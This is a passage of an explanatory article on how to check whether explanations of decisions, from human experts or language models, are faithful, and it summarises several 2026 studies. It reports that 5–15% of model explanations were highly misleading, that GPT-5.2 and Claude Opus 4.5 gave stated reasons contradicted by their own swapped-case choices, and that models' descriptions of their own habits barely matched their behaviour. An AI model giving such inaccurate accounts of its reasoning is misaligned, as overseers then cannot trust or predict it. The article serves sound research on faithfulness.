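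Almost any sensible advice may help a beginner, as GPT-4o's reminder to encourage the child probably did. A fair test therefore compares learners who receive the account with learners who receive other good advice, such as the standard manual, and not only with learners who receive nothing. Even a correct account may not help if the skill takes practice.

### Whether a language model's explanations help people predict it

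Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the prediction check to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It worked as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar question from the same data, about a patient who differs in at most two respects.
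3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the similar question. It does this once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predicting models. They measured the benefit of the explanations with a formula that they call normalised simulatability gain:

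gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that they eliminated 30% of the errors. Dividing by the original error rate matters because a nine-point rise means much more when there is little room for improvement. A rise from 90% to 99% would be a gain of 0.90.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain depended on the subject, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

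A plausible explanation from any source might help, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence of privileged access, but explanations from other models could provide most of the benefit, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected with people too.

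The gain was only about a third partly because models are inconsistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can predict it perfectly. The highest possible gain was an estimated 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models reached only about 35%, so their explanations still left out or misstated a lot.

Some explanations were worse than no explanation. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predicting models get the answer wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model.

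In one version of the trolley problem, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to continue again. A single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of questions.

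These questions all had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. The result also applies only to explanations of particular answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models to describe their general habits, such as how often they refuse harmless requests. These descriptions had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Like a mechanic, a model seems to give more useful answers about one case than about what it usually does.

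### Changing what the account calls important

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used policy capturing on language models and then changed the facts. In one task, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment, and named the quality that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the ratings to each model's choices and tested it on new problems.

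The weighted sums predicted 80% of the new choices, but the models named the quality that contributed most to the sum for a given problem only 61% of the time. (A quality's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that quality.) Some mismatches were near ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the mismatch rate was 42%, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

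When the weighted sum and the model's own answer disagree, the weighted sum could be wrong. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed one quality at a time from the descriptions. Removing the quality identified by the weighted sum changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The weighted sum was usually the better guide, but the models' own answers had some value.

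If changing a fact makes no difference in one case, the fact may still matter in others. For example, an applicant with enormous savings may get a loan whatever her income, even if income matters for other applicants. Changing facts is therefore most informative in borderline cases, where a small change could alter the decision.

This check is much easier with a language model than with a person, because in a new conversation the model normally has no record of the first version. A loan officer may recognise the application and repeat her earlier decision to seem consistent, so a researcher has to disguise it or wait a few weeks.

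### Why a false account can predict well

Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. That is a weaker requirement than matching the process that produced the behaviour. An observer who believes Claude's story about carrying the 1 will predict the correct answer to every sum, and Claude will usually give it. (The measured gain could still be near zero, since the observer would have predicted correct answers without the story.)

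A false account can also improve predictions. Suppose a colleague predicts which applicant in each pair the loan officer will choose. He believes she goes by income, but she goes by savings. If the applicant with the higher income also has more savings in 90 pairs out of 100, he will be right 90 times. He will be wrong about the other ten pairs, which are the only ones that can reveal his mistake.

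A good check therefore concentrates on cases where rival accounts lead to different predictions. To find them, the questioner needs a rival account, such as the textbook method, a model fitted to past decisions, or the guess of someone in the same trade who has never met the expert. The cases must also be close enough to the original for the account to apply. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer may predict the model's answer wrongly only because they don't know how heavy the model rates a dollar bill.

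Two methods can give the same correct answers but produce different mistakes. Someone who adds by carrying but forgets to carry the 1 will get 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low. They can't make that mistake with 32 + 45, because there is nothing to carry. Claude combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, so a bad estimate could make its answer to either sum ten too high or ten too low. If Claude answered 87 to 32 + 45, that would be evidence against the account that it carries the 1, though a correct answer would not be evidence for it. Response times can also help tell methods apart, as the typists' pauses after real mistakes did.

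Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for differences between introspection and separately learned descriptions, even when the behaviour is the same. Atkinson and colleagues did this by comparing 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, where one of each pair described its preferences accurately and the other didn't. Layer 38 mattered most for describing preferences in both groups. For choosing, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This test doesn't require anyone to read the descriptions, but so far it has worked only on models trained for the purpose.

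### Which check to run first

The best order for the checks depends mostly on how much time and money each one takes. It is worth repeating a few cases first to see how consistent the performer is, since no account can predict decisions that vary at random.

1. With a language model, start by changing the facts, because a few hundred trials cost little and take minutes. Use borderline cases. Discard the claim that a fact was decisive if changing it hardly ever changes the answer, especially if a fact that the model didn't mention often does.
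2. With a person, start with prediction, because past decisions may already be on record. If they aren't, the expert will have to judge new cases, which took Slovic's brokers about ten hours each. Choose 20 cases in which the account and its best rival predict opposite decisions. If the account is right in 15 or more, keep it, because luck alone would produce that only about 2% of the time. If it is right in five or fewer, discard it in favour of the rival. Anything in between calls for more cases.
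3. If the account survives and somebody needs it for training, test it on learners. This is the most expensive check, since it takes two groups of learners and possibly months of practice. If the learners do no better than others who used the existing manual, stop teaching the account, but don't conclude from this alone that it is false.

A failed check usually counts against one claim, not the whole account. The loan officer who is wrong about income may still be right that she prefers applicants who have held their jobs for a long time.
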